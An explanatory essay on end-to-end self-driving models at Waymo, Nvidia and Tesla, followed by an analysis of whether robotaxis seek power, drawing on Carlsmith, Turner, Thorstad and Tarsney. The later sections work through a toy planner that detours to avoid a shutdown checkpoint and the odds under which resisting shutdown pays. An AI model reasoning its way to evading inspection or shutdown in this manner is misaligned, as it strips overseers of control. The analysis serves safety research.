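In end-to-end driving, the parts of the network pass each other embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that acquire their meaning during training. Training adjusts every part, including those that process camera images, to reduce the difference between the network's path and the desired one. Engineers who train perception separately might penalise a half-metre error in locating a parked car across the street as much as the same error for a car cutting in ahead, whereas joint training penalises errors that affect the path. However, engineers cannot read an embedding as they can a list of objects.

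Early developers used separate models to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo now favours fewer, larger models but rejects a single network that turns pixels directly into steering.

### Learning from recorded driving

Training usually starts with imitation. Developers use recorded drives to train the network to predict where the driver took the car over the next few seconds from the camera images up to that moment. Nobody has to label the recordings, so the training set can be very large. Waymo trained EMMA, an experimental driving model, on 24 million recordings of 30 seconds each, or about 203,000 hours.

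Errors can compound in imitation learning. The network learns mostly from situations that competent drivers get into, which rarely include being half off the road. If a small mistake takes the car there, the network has few examples of how to recover, so it is likely to make a bigger mistake next.

Suppose the network makes *T* decisions, each with a small probability ε of being wrong. If it always recovers immediately, it will make about ε*T* wrong decisions. In the worst case, every decision after the first mistake is also wrong, and the expected number is roughly

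ε*T*²/2.

A network that makes ten decisions a second reaches *T* = 600 after a minute. If ε is one in 10,000, it makes an average of 0.06 wrong decisions in that minute when it recovers immediately from each error, and about 18 when it never recovers. Real networks fall between these extremes.

A test on recorded drives, known as an open-loop test, can miss this problem. The recording supplies the next image however the network steers, so a network that steers towards the kerb is back in its lane a moment later. In a closed-loop test, the network's output determines what it encounters next. Nvidia's paper on its driving model, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), acknowledges that good open-loop results may not carry over to closed-loop driving.

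### Reinforcement learning

Developers can teach a network to recover from mistakes through reinforcement learning, in which it drives in a simulator and its results are scored. Waymo's driving model receives rewards and penalties for its actions while simulated road users react to it. In simulation, the model can drift out of its lane and learn to get back without endangering anyone.

Waymo also trains the model on its fleet's driving on real roads. An automated Critic finds poor driving in the fleet's records, and the company generates better alternatives as training data. Waymo used to rely heavily on human driving for training, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its human-driven mileage, so the model can learn from corrected versions of its own driving.

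Nvidia uses a more limited form of reinforcement learning. Its model proposes several plans for the same recorded scene, and software scores each one. A plan scores better if it stays close to the human driver's path, avoids collisions and moves smoothly. Its score also rises if the model's written reasoning is sound and the path matches that reasoning. Training compares each score with the group's average. If three plans score 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3, and training shifts the model towards the plan that scored 6. But the model never carries out its plans, so it does not learn how other drivers would have reacted.

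A reward also covers only what its designers chose to score. If they penalised a simulated car for blocking traffic but never included a school bus in the simulation, the car might learn to move on when it should wait for one. Waymo's cars made a similar mistake in 2025, although the company traced it to a change in prediction, not to a badly chosen reward.

### EMMA, a research precursor

In 2024, Waymo researchers built EMMA, a driving model based on Gemini, Google's multimodal language model, which had already learned from text and images across the internet. EMMA receives video from cameras around the car, an instruction such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions. It outputs the car's next positions as text, and other software turns these coordinates into steering and acceleration.

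Hwang and colleagues tested EMMA on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes, each 20 seconds long. They measured the distance between the car's predicted and actual positions over the next three seconds.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Ego-MLP, a small network given the car's own motion but no images | 0.35 m |
| EMMA without Gemini's pretraining | 0.37 m |
| EMMA with Gemini's pretraining | 0.32 m |
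| EMMA with further training on Waymo's driving data | 0.29 m |

Gemini's broad pretraining reduced EMMA's error by about 14%. But Ego-MLP, which receives no images, came within three centimetres of the pretrained EMMA, because cars usually keep moving as they were a second ago. Average error over such driving is a poor measure of performance in the rare events where broad knowledge should matter most.

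Waymo's better evidence on how EMMA handles rare events is anecdotal. Waymo shows EMMA yielding to a dog, although it had not trained the model to detect dogs.

Training EMMA to write a rationale along with its path improved planning by 6.7% on Waymo's internal data. The rationale names important objects, describes their behaviour and states a driving decision. Writing the path before the rationale made no significant difference to planning, so the benefit may come from training on rationales rather than from reasoning before acting. A sensible rationale therefore may not reveal why the model chose a path.

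EMMA was not ready to drive a robotaxi. It used no lidar or radar, could process only short stretches of video, and needed more computing power than conventional models. Hwang reports that it planned worse in rain and at night than in good light.

### Inside Waymo's Foundation Model

Waymo uses some of these ideas in its Foundation Model, which has three main parts.

- **The Sensor Fusion Encoder** combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs objects, their properties and embeddings, and it works fast enough for immediate reactions.
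- **The Driving VLM** is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Gemini and then fine-tuned on driving. It works more slowly and interprets unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic.
- **The World Decoder** takes the outputs of both. It predicts what other road users will do, produces map features, and generates possible paths for the car.

A slide in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows the model also taking text prompts and the car's own history as inputs, and also producing written rationales.

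The design pairs a fast encoder with a slower vision-language model so that the car can react quickly. If the vision-language model took two seconds to interpret a scene, a car at 30 mph would travel 27 metres in that time. The encoder can trigger braking for an object ahead before the slower model has identified it.

Waymo trains the parts of its model jointly, end to end, so an error in the final path can change how the encoder processes sensor data. The model also outputs explicit objects, lanes and other features that engineers and software can check, unlike a single network with no readable output between the cameras and the steering.

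The full-sized models are too large to run in a car. Waymo trains a large teacher model, then trains a smaller student model to reproduce its outputs, a process called distillation. The teacher's outputs serve as labels, so the student can learn from scenes that no human has labelled. Distillation also passes on the teacher's mistakes, and a small student may lose some of the detail needed for rare cases.

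Waymo adapts the same Foundation Model to serve as the driver, the simulator and the Critic. An improvement in one can therefore help the others, but all three may share blind spots. If the underlying model misreads cones in an adjacent lane, the driver might enter the closure and the Critic might find nothing wrong. However, the Critic can use more computing power than the driver and look at what happened after the decision, such as police chasing the car. Waymo also uses human experts and feedback from riders, who may notice mistakes that its models miss.

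### Simulating events the fleet has rarely met

Waymo can simulate situations that would be dangerous or slow to collect on the road. Its World Model is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Genie 3 learned from a large and varied collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

According to Waymo, engineers can control a simulated scene in three ways. They can change the car's actions, for example to see what would have happened if it had kept going instead of yielding. They can rearrange the lanes, signals and other road users. They can describe a change in words, such as "night" or "snow". The World Model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

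The World Model can depart further from a recorded drive than a simulator that reconstructs the scene from camera footage. If the simulated car turns down a street that the original car only drove past, the simulator has few images of that street to reconstruct it from, but the World Model can generate it.

The generated street may look convincing and still be wrong. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado and an elephant, but the company published no measurements of how closely the simulated sensor data matches reality. It could compare common scenes with real recordings, but few lidar recordings of elephants exist, so the simulation is hardest to check in the rare cases where Waymo most needs it.

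Simulating an event does not ensure that a car can handle it. Waymo's simulation demonstrations in February 2026 included a flooded suburban street, but two months later one of its cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio.

### Tesla, Wayve and Nvidia

Tesla, the British company Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi are developing networks that turn sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. The companies claim their systems reason in a humanlike way. Axios gives no test results for Wayve or Waabi, so its account doesn't show whether either drives better or worse than Waymo.

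HackerNoon's *Gran Turismo 2026* reports that in early 2026 a Model 3 using Tesla's Full Self-Driving drove 2,732 miles from Los Angeles to South Carolina without its owner, David Moss, touching the wheel or pedals. HackerNoon publishes outside contributors, and this was one owner's trip with a driver ready to take over, not a controlled test.

One trip without an intervention is also weak statistical evidence. If the system needed an intervention every 912 miles on average, the chance of completing the trip without one would still be

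e^(−2732/912) ≈ 0.05.

Human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles. The drive suggests that Tesla's software can handle long stretches of road, but federal investigations into red-light violations and driving in poor visibility are better evidence of its weaknesses.

Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 uses a vision-language model to write a short explanation of what the car should do and why. A smaller network then turns this into a path covering about six seconds. In road tests, the process took 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres. This counts against Waymo's claim that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control. However, the experiments used only two front-facing cameras, and changing lanes also requires a view behind the car.

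Nvidia compared two versions of its driving model, one that reasons and one that only outputs a path. On difficult recorded scenes, reasoning reduced the average position error from 0.99 to 0.87 metres. The error was measured on whichever of six proposed paths came closest to the human driver's. A car on the road has to choose one path in advance, so the measure understates the error of both versions.

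In simulation, the reasoning version left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. Nvidia used 75 difficult 20-second scenes, 25 minutes of driving in total. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and did not react to the car. Nvidia also excluded events in which the car had strayed more than four metres from the recorded path, because the simulated images become less reliable there, so some of the worst failures may not have been counted. The results support adding reasoning to a driving model, but they do not show that the model can drive without a human.

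### Moving to a new city

End-to-end driving is attractive mainly because it may transfer to a new city with little engineering. Lanes, cyclists and junctions are similar in many places, so a network trained on enough varied driving might not need a detailed map or new rules. Instead of a detailed map, EMMA needed only directions like those from a navigation app.

Some evidence supports this. Nvidia collected 80,000 hours of driving in more than 1,700 cities across 25 countries and tested its model only in areas excluded from the training data, so the model could not have memorised the test streets. Waymo's researchers also found that EMMA was still improving when trained on all 24 million examples, so more data may extend its range further.

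Nvidia drew both its training and test data from the United States and Europe, so the tests are weaker evidence of how the model would drive on another continent with unfamiliar signs and driving habits. A company entering a new city also has to show that its cars are safe there, which takes more than a low average error.

In thezvi's *Advancements In Self-Driving Cars*, the journalist Timothy Lee identifies the supply of cars as the big question for Waymo in 2026 and points out that some cities need new laws before driverless cars can operate. Mapping may therefore not be what holds Waymo back, since a competitor without maps would save some work but still need cars, depots and permits.

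### Waymo's case against a single network

On 26 August 2026, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale of its service.

His strongest argument is for independent checks. A network can produce a dangerous path for reasons that engineers cannot identify, and collisions are irreversible. Waymo therefore uses a separate, AI-based layer to test every path against physical limits and traffic laws. This layer can reject a path that would hit a detected car, even if engineers don't know why the driving model produced it.

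The check's value depends on how independent it is of the driving model. Suppose the model proposes a dangerous path every 100,000 miles. A checker that catches 99% of them would let one through every 10 million miles. But if half of the dangerous paths result from a misreading that the checker shares, and it catches none of those and 99% of the rest, one would get through about every 198,000 miles.

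Waymo describes its validation layer as independent, but the layer uses some signals from the World Decoder, so the two could share mistakes. The layer did not prevent Waymo's cars from entering closed freeway lanes in October and November. Either it shared the driving model's error or its checks did not cover the closures well enough. The layer may have blocked many other dangerous paths, but Waymo would need to publish the layer's record to show how much it helps.

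Thirumalai also argues for using several types of sensor and detailed maps. Radar can detect objects through rain and fog that obscure the cameras' view. Maps help when visibility is poor and leave the onboard computer more capacity to handle new hazards. These are good engineering reasons, but Waymo's 200 million miles do not show that cameras alone would fail, because its driverless fleet has always used other sensors too. A fair comparison would test the same system with and without lidar and radar. Axios reports that Waymo found visibility far better with all three sensors during training, but gives no figures.

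He also describes improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone as a "false summit". Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* treats this as an attack on Tesla. Supervised driving can hide failures, because a human may brake before the software's mistake has any consequences. But a developer can use supervised miles to improve its software and then test it without a driver, as Waymo does in each new city. Supervised miles are therefore not enough on their own, but this doesn't mean a driver-assistance system can never become driverless.

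Waymo would benefit commercially from a standard that requires maps, several sensors and years of driverless testing, because it already has them. The case for an independent check is still persuasive, and an end-to-end developer could add one without giving up its driving model. Waymo has published less evidence that every competitor needs lidar or detailed maps.

### What becomes of the domain?

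When engineers build each skill separately, the operational design domain roughly matches the skills they have built. If nobody has built software to detect tram signals, streets with trams stay outside the domain. A learned driver might handle tram signals even if nobody planned for them, or fail in a common situation that was rare in its training data.

The network's competence also has no simple boundary. It may drive well in rain, at night or through road works, but badly when all three occur together. A domain with ten attributes and three possible values for each has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Nvidia's 80,000 hours of data would average about 80 minutes per combination, and in practice most of the driving would fall into a few common ones. Many combinations don't need separate training, because the network can apply what it learned elsewhere, but it is difficult to find out which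 ones do need it.

A learned driving model has no built-in way to detect conditions it can't handle. A model trained to output a path will output one for an image of a blizzard, even if its training data contained no similar image. It can learn to pull over, and Nvidia's labels include that manoeuvre. The company also lists weather, construction and school-bus rules among the possible causes of a driving decision. But a model that learns to slow down in fog does not necessarily learn when the fog is too thick to continue.

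The operational design domain remains useful because it defines where the developer claims the car can drive and where the developer must provide evidence. For a learned system, that evidence has to come mainly from testing rather than from a list of skills that engineers built. Limits set on a map work regardless of how the network learned to drive, but conditions that only the car can detect need an onboard monitor.

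### Can a vision-language model monitor the domain?

Vision-language models seem well suited to recognising domain conditions because engineers could describe a new condition in words instead of collecting thousands of images and training a detector for it. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models could recognise these conditions without task-specific training.

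The researchers, most of whom work at Volkswagen, collected 2,320 images, ten for each of 232 concepts. The concepts included road markings, signs, scenery, weather and problems such as hard-to-read signs. They excluded moving objects such as pedestrians, for which specialised detectors already exist. They gave each image one main label and measured recall, the share of images in which the model found the labelled concept.

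GPT-4o's recall rose from 0.40 to 0.73 when the researchers replaced one long list of concepts with five prompts that split the task, each written for a different kind of expert and requiring step-by-step reasoning. The five prompts used about 24,000 tokens of instructions per image, compared with about 1,400 for the list, and the image had to be submitted five times.

Extra steps sometimes lowered recall. It fell to 0.36 when the researchers told the model to review its first answers, and to 0.22 when they had it identify the type of road first and then consider only the concepts that fitted. Errors in the first step carried over to the next, so a model checking its own work is a poor substitute for an independent monitor.

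Using the best prompts, the researchers then compared four models.

| Model | Recall, all concepts | Recall, weather |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 |

Even the best model missed the labelled concept in more than a quarter of the images. The weather category has only 120 images, so GPT-4o's lead over Gemini there is about four images.

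The main test also did not measure false alarms, which matter because an unnecessary stop can be dangerous. Ünal and colleagues therefore ran a second test on Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street images with more common objects. GPT-4o found 92% of the objects, but 18% of its detections were wrong. Gemini found 98%, but 29% of its detections were wrong. The models did better on these common objects than on the detailed domain conditions, so a good score on ordinary street scenes can overstate how well a model would monitor a domain.

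The researchers conclude that the models are not reliable enough to monitor the operational design domain alone in a car. They recommend using the models offline, where a person can correct mistakes, for instance to check a route before opening it. This is reasonable, although an offline check cannot detect later changes, such as a lane closure.

The experiment's results are hard to apply to driving for two reasons. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. But the researchers chose clear images, mostly taken in daylight, while a car has to detect its limits in the dark and with dirt on its cameras.

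Video would give the car more chances to recognize a condition, but consecutive images are nearly identical, so a model that misreads a row of cones once is likely to misread it again. If its errors were independent, a model that missed a condition 27% of the time would miss it in five consecutive images only 0.14% of the time. The actual rate would probably be higher.

Better recognition would also solve only part of the problem. A monitor that correctly detects fog must still determine whether the fog is too thick for this car. That limit depends on the car's sensors, speed and brakes, which general pretraining does not cover, so the developer has to measure it.

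### What broad pretraining adds

Broad pretraining teaches a driving model about things that rarely appear in driving records, which can help it interpret a burning vehicle, a flock of birds taking off, or a traffic controller waving cars through a red light. It also lets engineers describe new conditions in words. The improvements measured so far are useful but modest, and models still need driving data. Even with Gemini's pretraining, EMMA improved further when it trained on more of Waymo's own data.

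Pretraining a model does not change what the car can do with the model's outputs. Waymo's Foundation Model produces paths, predictions about other road users, map features, signals for checking paths, and text about the scene. The car can carry out a path by steering, braking and accelerating. The underlying language model may have learned about banking or programming, but a driving system does not need to connect it to a bank account or a programming tool.

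EMMA illustrates the difference because it writes its path as ordinary text. In principle, the same model could write a poem, but the software that controls the car could not use it because it would contain no coordinates. What the model can affect depends on which of its outputs the developer connects to the car and to anything outside it. Whether broader knowledge makes power-seeking more likely is a separate question.

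## Why robotaxis do not seek power

A robotaxi plans and carries out its own manoeuvres on public streets, but the reported failures include no clear case of one trying to gain resources or stop staff from switching it off. Some researchers expect advanced AI agents to do both, because power is useful for almost any goal. Robotaxis are evidence against that expectation only if they meet the conditions the argument for it depends on.

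### The argument from instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same intermediate goals useful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists several, among them survival, resources, better reasoning, better technology and protection of the agent's existing goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine that fetches coffee. It can't fetch coffee when it is off, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

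In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) calls these intermediate goals power, meaning whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. He hypothesizes that capable systems will seek power by default if they plan, understand what power would do for them, and have objectives that differ from what their designers intended. He presents this as an empirical claim that could have exceptions.

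A system can have a faulty objective and do serious harm without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, supplies only one of the two towns it should serve. It would be seeking power in his sense if it also hacked into extra computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers trying to take it off the grid. Waymo's school-bus failures resemble the case without hacking or resistance. The cars gave too much priority to clearing the way for a bus, which endangered children but gained the cars nothing they could use later.

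### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith limits his argument to systems with three properties.

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes and executes plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** The model it plans with is broad enough to represent what gaining or keeping power over people and the real world would cause.

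Carlsmith counts various self-driving cars as agentic planners, "at least on my current understanding". A thermostat does not qualify, because it reacts to the temperature without using a model to choose among plans. But he thinks self-driving cars lack strategic awareness. By his test, a system has strategic awareness if it can work out, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and if it uses that knowledge when it plans.

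Carlsmith gives his reason in a footnote, though he says he has not investigated the matter. As he understood it, a self-driving car combines route planning like that of Google Maps, which relies on a "fairly impoverished model of the world", with short-term predictions of what other road users will do. Neither could be used to answer questions about computing power or shutdown.

Carlsmith's description was reasonable for 2021 but needs updating. Waymo's Foundation Model now includes a vision-language model trained using Gemini, which can write about what happens when someone switches off a machine. The smaller model in the car may have lost some of that knowledge. Even if it hasn't, the car passes Carlsmith's test only if its planner uses the knowledge to choose where to drive, and nothing Waymo has published suggests that it does. His verdict therefore probably still holds, but it now depends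 less on what the model has learned and more on how Waymo connects the model to the planner.

Robotaxis also lack advanced capability in Carlsmith's sense. Driving better than most people is valuable, but it brings much less power than skill at hacking or military strategy.

### A car that could avoid the off switch

A planner could avoid shutdown without having survival as a goal. Suppose a robotaxi's planner maximises the expected value of the current trip, and completing the trip is worth *V* = $20. The direct route passes a checkpoint where staff switch off *p* = 5% of cars for inspection, which ends the trip. A detour avoids the checkpoint but costs *c* = $0.40 in time and electricity.

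On the direct route, the expected value is

(1 − *p*)*V* = 0.95 × $20 = $19.

On the detour, it is

*V* − *c* = $20 − $0.40 = $19.60.

The planner therefore chooses the detour. In general, avoiding the checkpoint pays when *V* − *c* is greater than (1 − *p*)*V*, which simplifies to

*pV* > *c*.

Here *pV* is $1, so the planner would accept any detour that costs less. The calculation has no term for survival, so shutdown matters only because it ends the trip.

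If the company has closed the detour on its map, the planner can choose only the direct route, worth $19. Avoiding inspection would still be worth $1, but the car has no way to do it.

Now suppose the detour is open, but the planner's model of the world contains only roads, distances and speeds. The model cannot represent the checkpoint or its danger to the trip, so the planner values the direct route at $20 and the detour at $19.60, and takes the direct route.

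A route planner might still learn to avoid the checkpoint without being able to identify it as one. If the company trained the planner on completed trips, and cars on that road often failed to arrive, training could lower the road's score, as it would for a road with frequent traffic jams. The cars would then avoid inspection even though the planner had no representation of shutdown. This would not be power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense, but a company would want to know about it.

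A short planning horizon can also keep the car on the direct route, even if the planner has information about the checkpoint. If the planner scores only the next ten seconds of driving and the checkpoint is ten minutes away, taking the detour lowers the score immediately, while its benefit comes too late to be included.

Extending the planner's objective over months gives it a much stronger incentive to avoid shutdown, even if the car and its off switch stay the same. If the planner counted every future trip, and a car that failed inspection would miss 500 trips worth $20 each, the loss would be $10,000. The planner would then accept a cost of up to 5% of that, or $500, to avoid the checkpoint.

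### When the attempt might fail

The toy problem assumes that the detour always works. In a later essay, Carlsmith concedes that he left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. Even if power would be useful to an agent, seeking it may not be the agent's best choice.

Carlsmith now sets out three groups of conditions. The agency conditions are that the system makes plans, acts on them, follows them through, and considers plans that involve seeking power. The motivation conditions are that it cares about results in the world, and over a long enough period to gain and use power. In his example, an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from extra computers but not have time to hack into them. The incentive condition is that seeking power is better, by the system's own standards, than its best permitted option.

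This last comparison depends on how good the permitted option is, how much the system values the power it could gain, how much it dislikes the steps needed to gain that power, and how much it dislikes trying and failing.

The checkpoint can illustrate the effect of failure. Suppose the detour succeeds with probability *s*. If it fails, staff switch off the car and the planner counts an additional loss *F* = $50. The detour now pays only if

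*sV* − (1 − *s*)*F* − *c* > (1 − *p*)*V*.

With the earlier numbers, the chance of success, *s*, has to exceed 99.1%, because the permitted option is already worth $19 and a failed attempt is costly.

The incentive changes when the car is very likely to lose the trip anyway. If staff switch off 90% of cars at the checkpoint, the direct route is worth only $2, and the detour is the better choice once its chance of success exceeds about 75%. A system that predicts imminent shutdown has less to lose by resisting, so tests in which shutdown is unlikely may miss the cases in which it would resist.

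Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments often skip this comparison by imagining an AI that could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such a system would face little risk of failure. A robotaxi is close to the opposite extreme, because its owner can track it, stop sending it passengers, and wait for its battery to run down.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is common across goals without relying on invented numbers like those above. Thorstad (2024) examines two leading attempts in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.

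In the better-known paper, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. They define a state's power, roughly, as the average value an agent could achieve from there across the rewards it might have. To compare states, they shuffle the same set of rewards among them. They prove that a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer under most of these shuffles, and that under certain conditions moving towards more options is usually the better choice.

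In a simplified case, a machine can either shut down or stay on and settle permanently in one of three other states. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so a machine that maximized only the reward of its final state would avoid shutdown in the other 18, or 75%.

Turner and colleagues go further and conjecture that the best plans for far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad points out that they do not prove this. Showing that agents tend to avoid shutdown is also much weaker than showing that they would disempower humanity, which the argument for catastrophe needs. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

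His most effective objection is a counterexample called Dreamland. It adds 12 harmless states to the simplified machine, which only counts sheep in those states and can never leave them. Dreamland makes up 12 of the 16 states, so one of its states has the highest reward in 75% of the shuffles. By the same reasoning used to predict resistance to shutdown, most machines would choose to count sheep forever.

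Thorstad concludes that defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. If a sophisticated agent would see that all the Dreamland states are much alike, then counting states does not predict its behavior, and the argument about shutdown also fails. If the agent would instead enter Dreamland, designers can easily make it harmless.

The first half of the dilemma is persuasive. The second is less so, because a robotaxi that preferred Dreamland would carry no passengers, and the company would then train it to value trips more. That training could also make it prefer trips to shutdown. The company would still need an objective that makes the car drive willingly and stop when told. Finding one may be easy for a car, but Dreamland does not show how to find one for every agent.

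In the other theorem Thorstad examines, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) divide the universe into regions and prove that an agent indifferent to what happens in one region will take that region's resources whenever doing so helps the agent elsewhere. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, and gives the example that he cares little for coffee beans and grinds them every morning. Designers could make an agent give high weight to the region where humans live, and the theorem does not show that they would fail to do so.

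Thorstad makes the same complaint about Turner's shuffles, since real designers do not assign rewards at random. Robotaxi companies, for example, deliberately build cars that pull over and stop. Thorstad also objects that such models describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to weigh the reasons against doing so, although existing AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements. Carlsmith anticipated part of this objection in 2021, when he wrote that he expects capable systems to understand what people want and thinks the difficulty is getting them to pursue it. Thorstad is right that a theorem about random rewards cannot settle how difficult this is, but his criticism does not show that it is easy.

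### A more general result, and its limits

Tarsney (2025) tries to preserve what is right in the idea that agents pursue power by default, without relying on the reward models that Thorstad criticises. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* represents an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which is a set of final outcomes with a probability for each. One position confers more power than another if it offers every lottery that the other offers and at least one more.

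Tarsney then imagines an agent with randomly generated goals. The random process treats all outcomes alike, can produce any set of goals, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything. Tarsney proves that such an agent, if it maximises expected value, is more likely to choose the position with more power. That position offers extra lotteries, which might include one that suits the agent's goals better, and the agent gives up nothing by having them.

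His stronger result is that when one position improves on another in every direction, as having more money or energy might, an agent with random goals will almost certainly choose the better one. It will accept some loss or a small enough risk to reach it.

Staying on usually fits this pattern because it adds options. With some idealisation, a car that stays on can do everything a switched-off car can, by remaining parked, and it can also drive. The idealisation can fail if the car stays on by evading its staff, because the company might then recall the whole fleet, and the car could no longer reach the future it would have had by complying.

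Tarsney acknowledges that most real choices involve trade-offs, so one position rarely offers all the options of another. A robotaxi at the airport can reach some passengers sooner than one downtown, but others later. Neither position has more power in his sense, so his theorem cannot predict which one an agent with unknown goals would choose. He expects the theorem to be more useful for predicting agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

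Tarsney's result supports a modest form of instrumental convergence, but it has little bearing on robotaxis, because a company chooses its car's objective and the car rarely faces a choice between having more options and fewer. Tarsney also thinks it is unclear whether undesirable tendencies will be difficult to train out of AI agents.

### Five explanations for the cars' behaviour

At least five features of a robotaxi could explain why it doesn't seek power. These explanations lead to different expectations about what would happen if a vision-language model gave the car much broader knowledge.

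| Explanation | Effect of broader knowledge |
|---|---|
| The car has few outputs | None, until developers connect new outputs |
| Its world model is limited | More risk, if the planner uses the knowledge |
| Its objectives are short | None, while the planner looks only seconds ahead |
| Training never rewarded power-seeking | Little in familiar situations, uncertain in new ones |
| Humans own all the resources | More risk, if the car learns how to obtain them |

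Robotaxis do not seek power in large part because their outputs are limited. A robotaxi can do little except steer, brake, accelerate and send requests to remote staff, so little power is available to it. It could still resist by driving away from a technician or, in principle, by sending requests that mislead remote staff.

Short-term objectives explain why most of the remaining systems do not seek power. Nvidia's driving model plans about six seconds ahead. Carlsmith points out that short-term planners have less reason to deceive people or gather resources, because the benefits usually come later, though a very capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time. Waymo's route planner looks further ahead than six seconds, but it needs only information about the road network. No part of the car is known to have both a long-term objective and an understanding of shutdown.

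The limited world model explains why robotaxis do not seek power less well now than it did in 2021. Carlsmith observed that year that training a system on large amounts of internet text is a poor way to keep it ignorant of its strategic situation. Adding a vision-language model would be a cause for concern if a lack of knowledge were the only thing preventing robotaxis from seeking power, but their other features make it much less worrying.

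The explanation from training is harder to assess. Recorded human driving contains few examples of a car evading its owner, so a network that imitates it has little such behavior to copy. But an agent can learn to control resources without being directly rewarded for it. Carlsmith describes an OpenAI experiment in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek in a space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, yet they learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could use them. They were able to discover in the simulation that controlling the ramps helped them win.

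Training in a driving simulator could also inadvertently teach a car to delay being stopped, if engineers sometimes ended simulated trips early and the car could influence when they did so. Developers can guard against this by leaving such opportunities out of the training or penalising their use, so a company that adds reinforcement learning should check which it has done.

Human ownership is the weakest of the five explanations. Waymo owns the cars and controls the service, so a car could gain resources only by taking them from somebody. This makes success unlikely but does not remove the incentive. Humans also own nearly everything a more capable agent might want, so ownership cannot explain why a car would behave differently from that agent.

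Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations in a simulator. They could give a driving model a checkpoint like the one in the toy problem, then vary whether a detour exists, whether the model has information about the inspections, and how far ahead its score extends. If the model took the detour only when all three conditions favoured it, that would support the toy analysis. If it took the detour without that information, training would be the more likely cause.

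### What incident reports can reveal

Misreading the road better explains two Waymo failures that look like attempts to escape control. One car sped up in a closed section of freeway while police chased it, and another tried to get around police cars on Interstate 280. Neither car gained any lasting advantage from evading the police. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman also moved when it should have stayed still, because it had misjudged where she was.

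Crash reports are a poor way to detect power-seeking, because companies file them only after collisions. A car that took an extra minute to obey a shutdown command would probably not appear in them. Investigators looking for faults in perception or planning might also classify a subtle case of power-seeking as one of those faults.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a fleet resists shutdown in small ways, and that public reports would reveal this resistance 10% of the time. Finding no such report should lower their estimate only to about 0.9%. The cars' design, especially their few outputs and short planning horizons, is better evidence that they do not seek power.

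Companies could collect more direct evidence by recording every shutdown command, how long the car took to comply, and what it would otherwise have done next. Slower compliance before valuable trips would be worth investigating, although heavier traffic at busy times might explain it.

### Physical autonomy is not enough

The record is good enough to refute the simpler claim that any machine able to plan and act by itself in the physical world will seek power. If that were true, thousands of robotaxis would be seeking power now. People might miss small acts of resistance, but they would notice if robotaxis generally fled depots or seized charging stations.

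Instrumental convergence is a claim about agents that understand what power would do for them. Robotaxis lack this understanding, which is supposed to lead agents to seek power, so their behavior provides little evidence about whether the claim is true. Similarly, a study of people who never drink provides little evidence about how a medicine interacts with alcohol.

In his later essay, Carlsmith argues that existing AI agents already meet many of the agency and motivation conditions for seeking power, though he is much less sure about the incentive condition. A general AI agent that works only on a computer may satisfy more of these conditions than a car, even without a body. If it can write code, send messages and spend money, it also has many more ways to act on an incentive to gain power.

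### Narrow services or broader agents?

Robotaxis might also be evidence that companies can automate valuable work without building strategically aware agents. The researcher Eric Drexler has argued that advanced AI could take the form of many services that each perform a limited task. One service might translate documents, another design components, and another drive cars. Together they could do a great deal of work, although none would need a broad objective.

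Driving partly supports this view. Carlsmith remarks that people might have expected automated driving to require a broad understanding of what is going on, yet the cars of 2021 had little of it. He concludes that predictions about which abilities a task needs are often wrong. Waymo now uses a vision-language model, which qualifies that conclusion, but the car's task is still only to drive.

Specialisation makes safety easier when the speciality confers little power. Driving is a poor route to power, which is partly why a robotaxi benefits from being narrow. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that is skilled at one kind of scientific research but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It could help cure cancer and would be much less dangerous than a system with all those skills. But a narrow system that specialised in breaking into computers and copying itself could be very dangerous.

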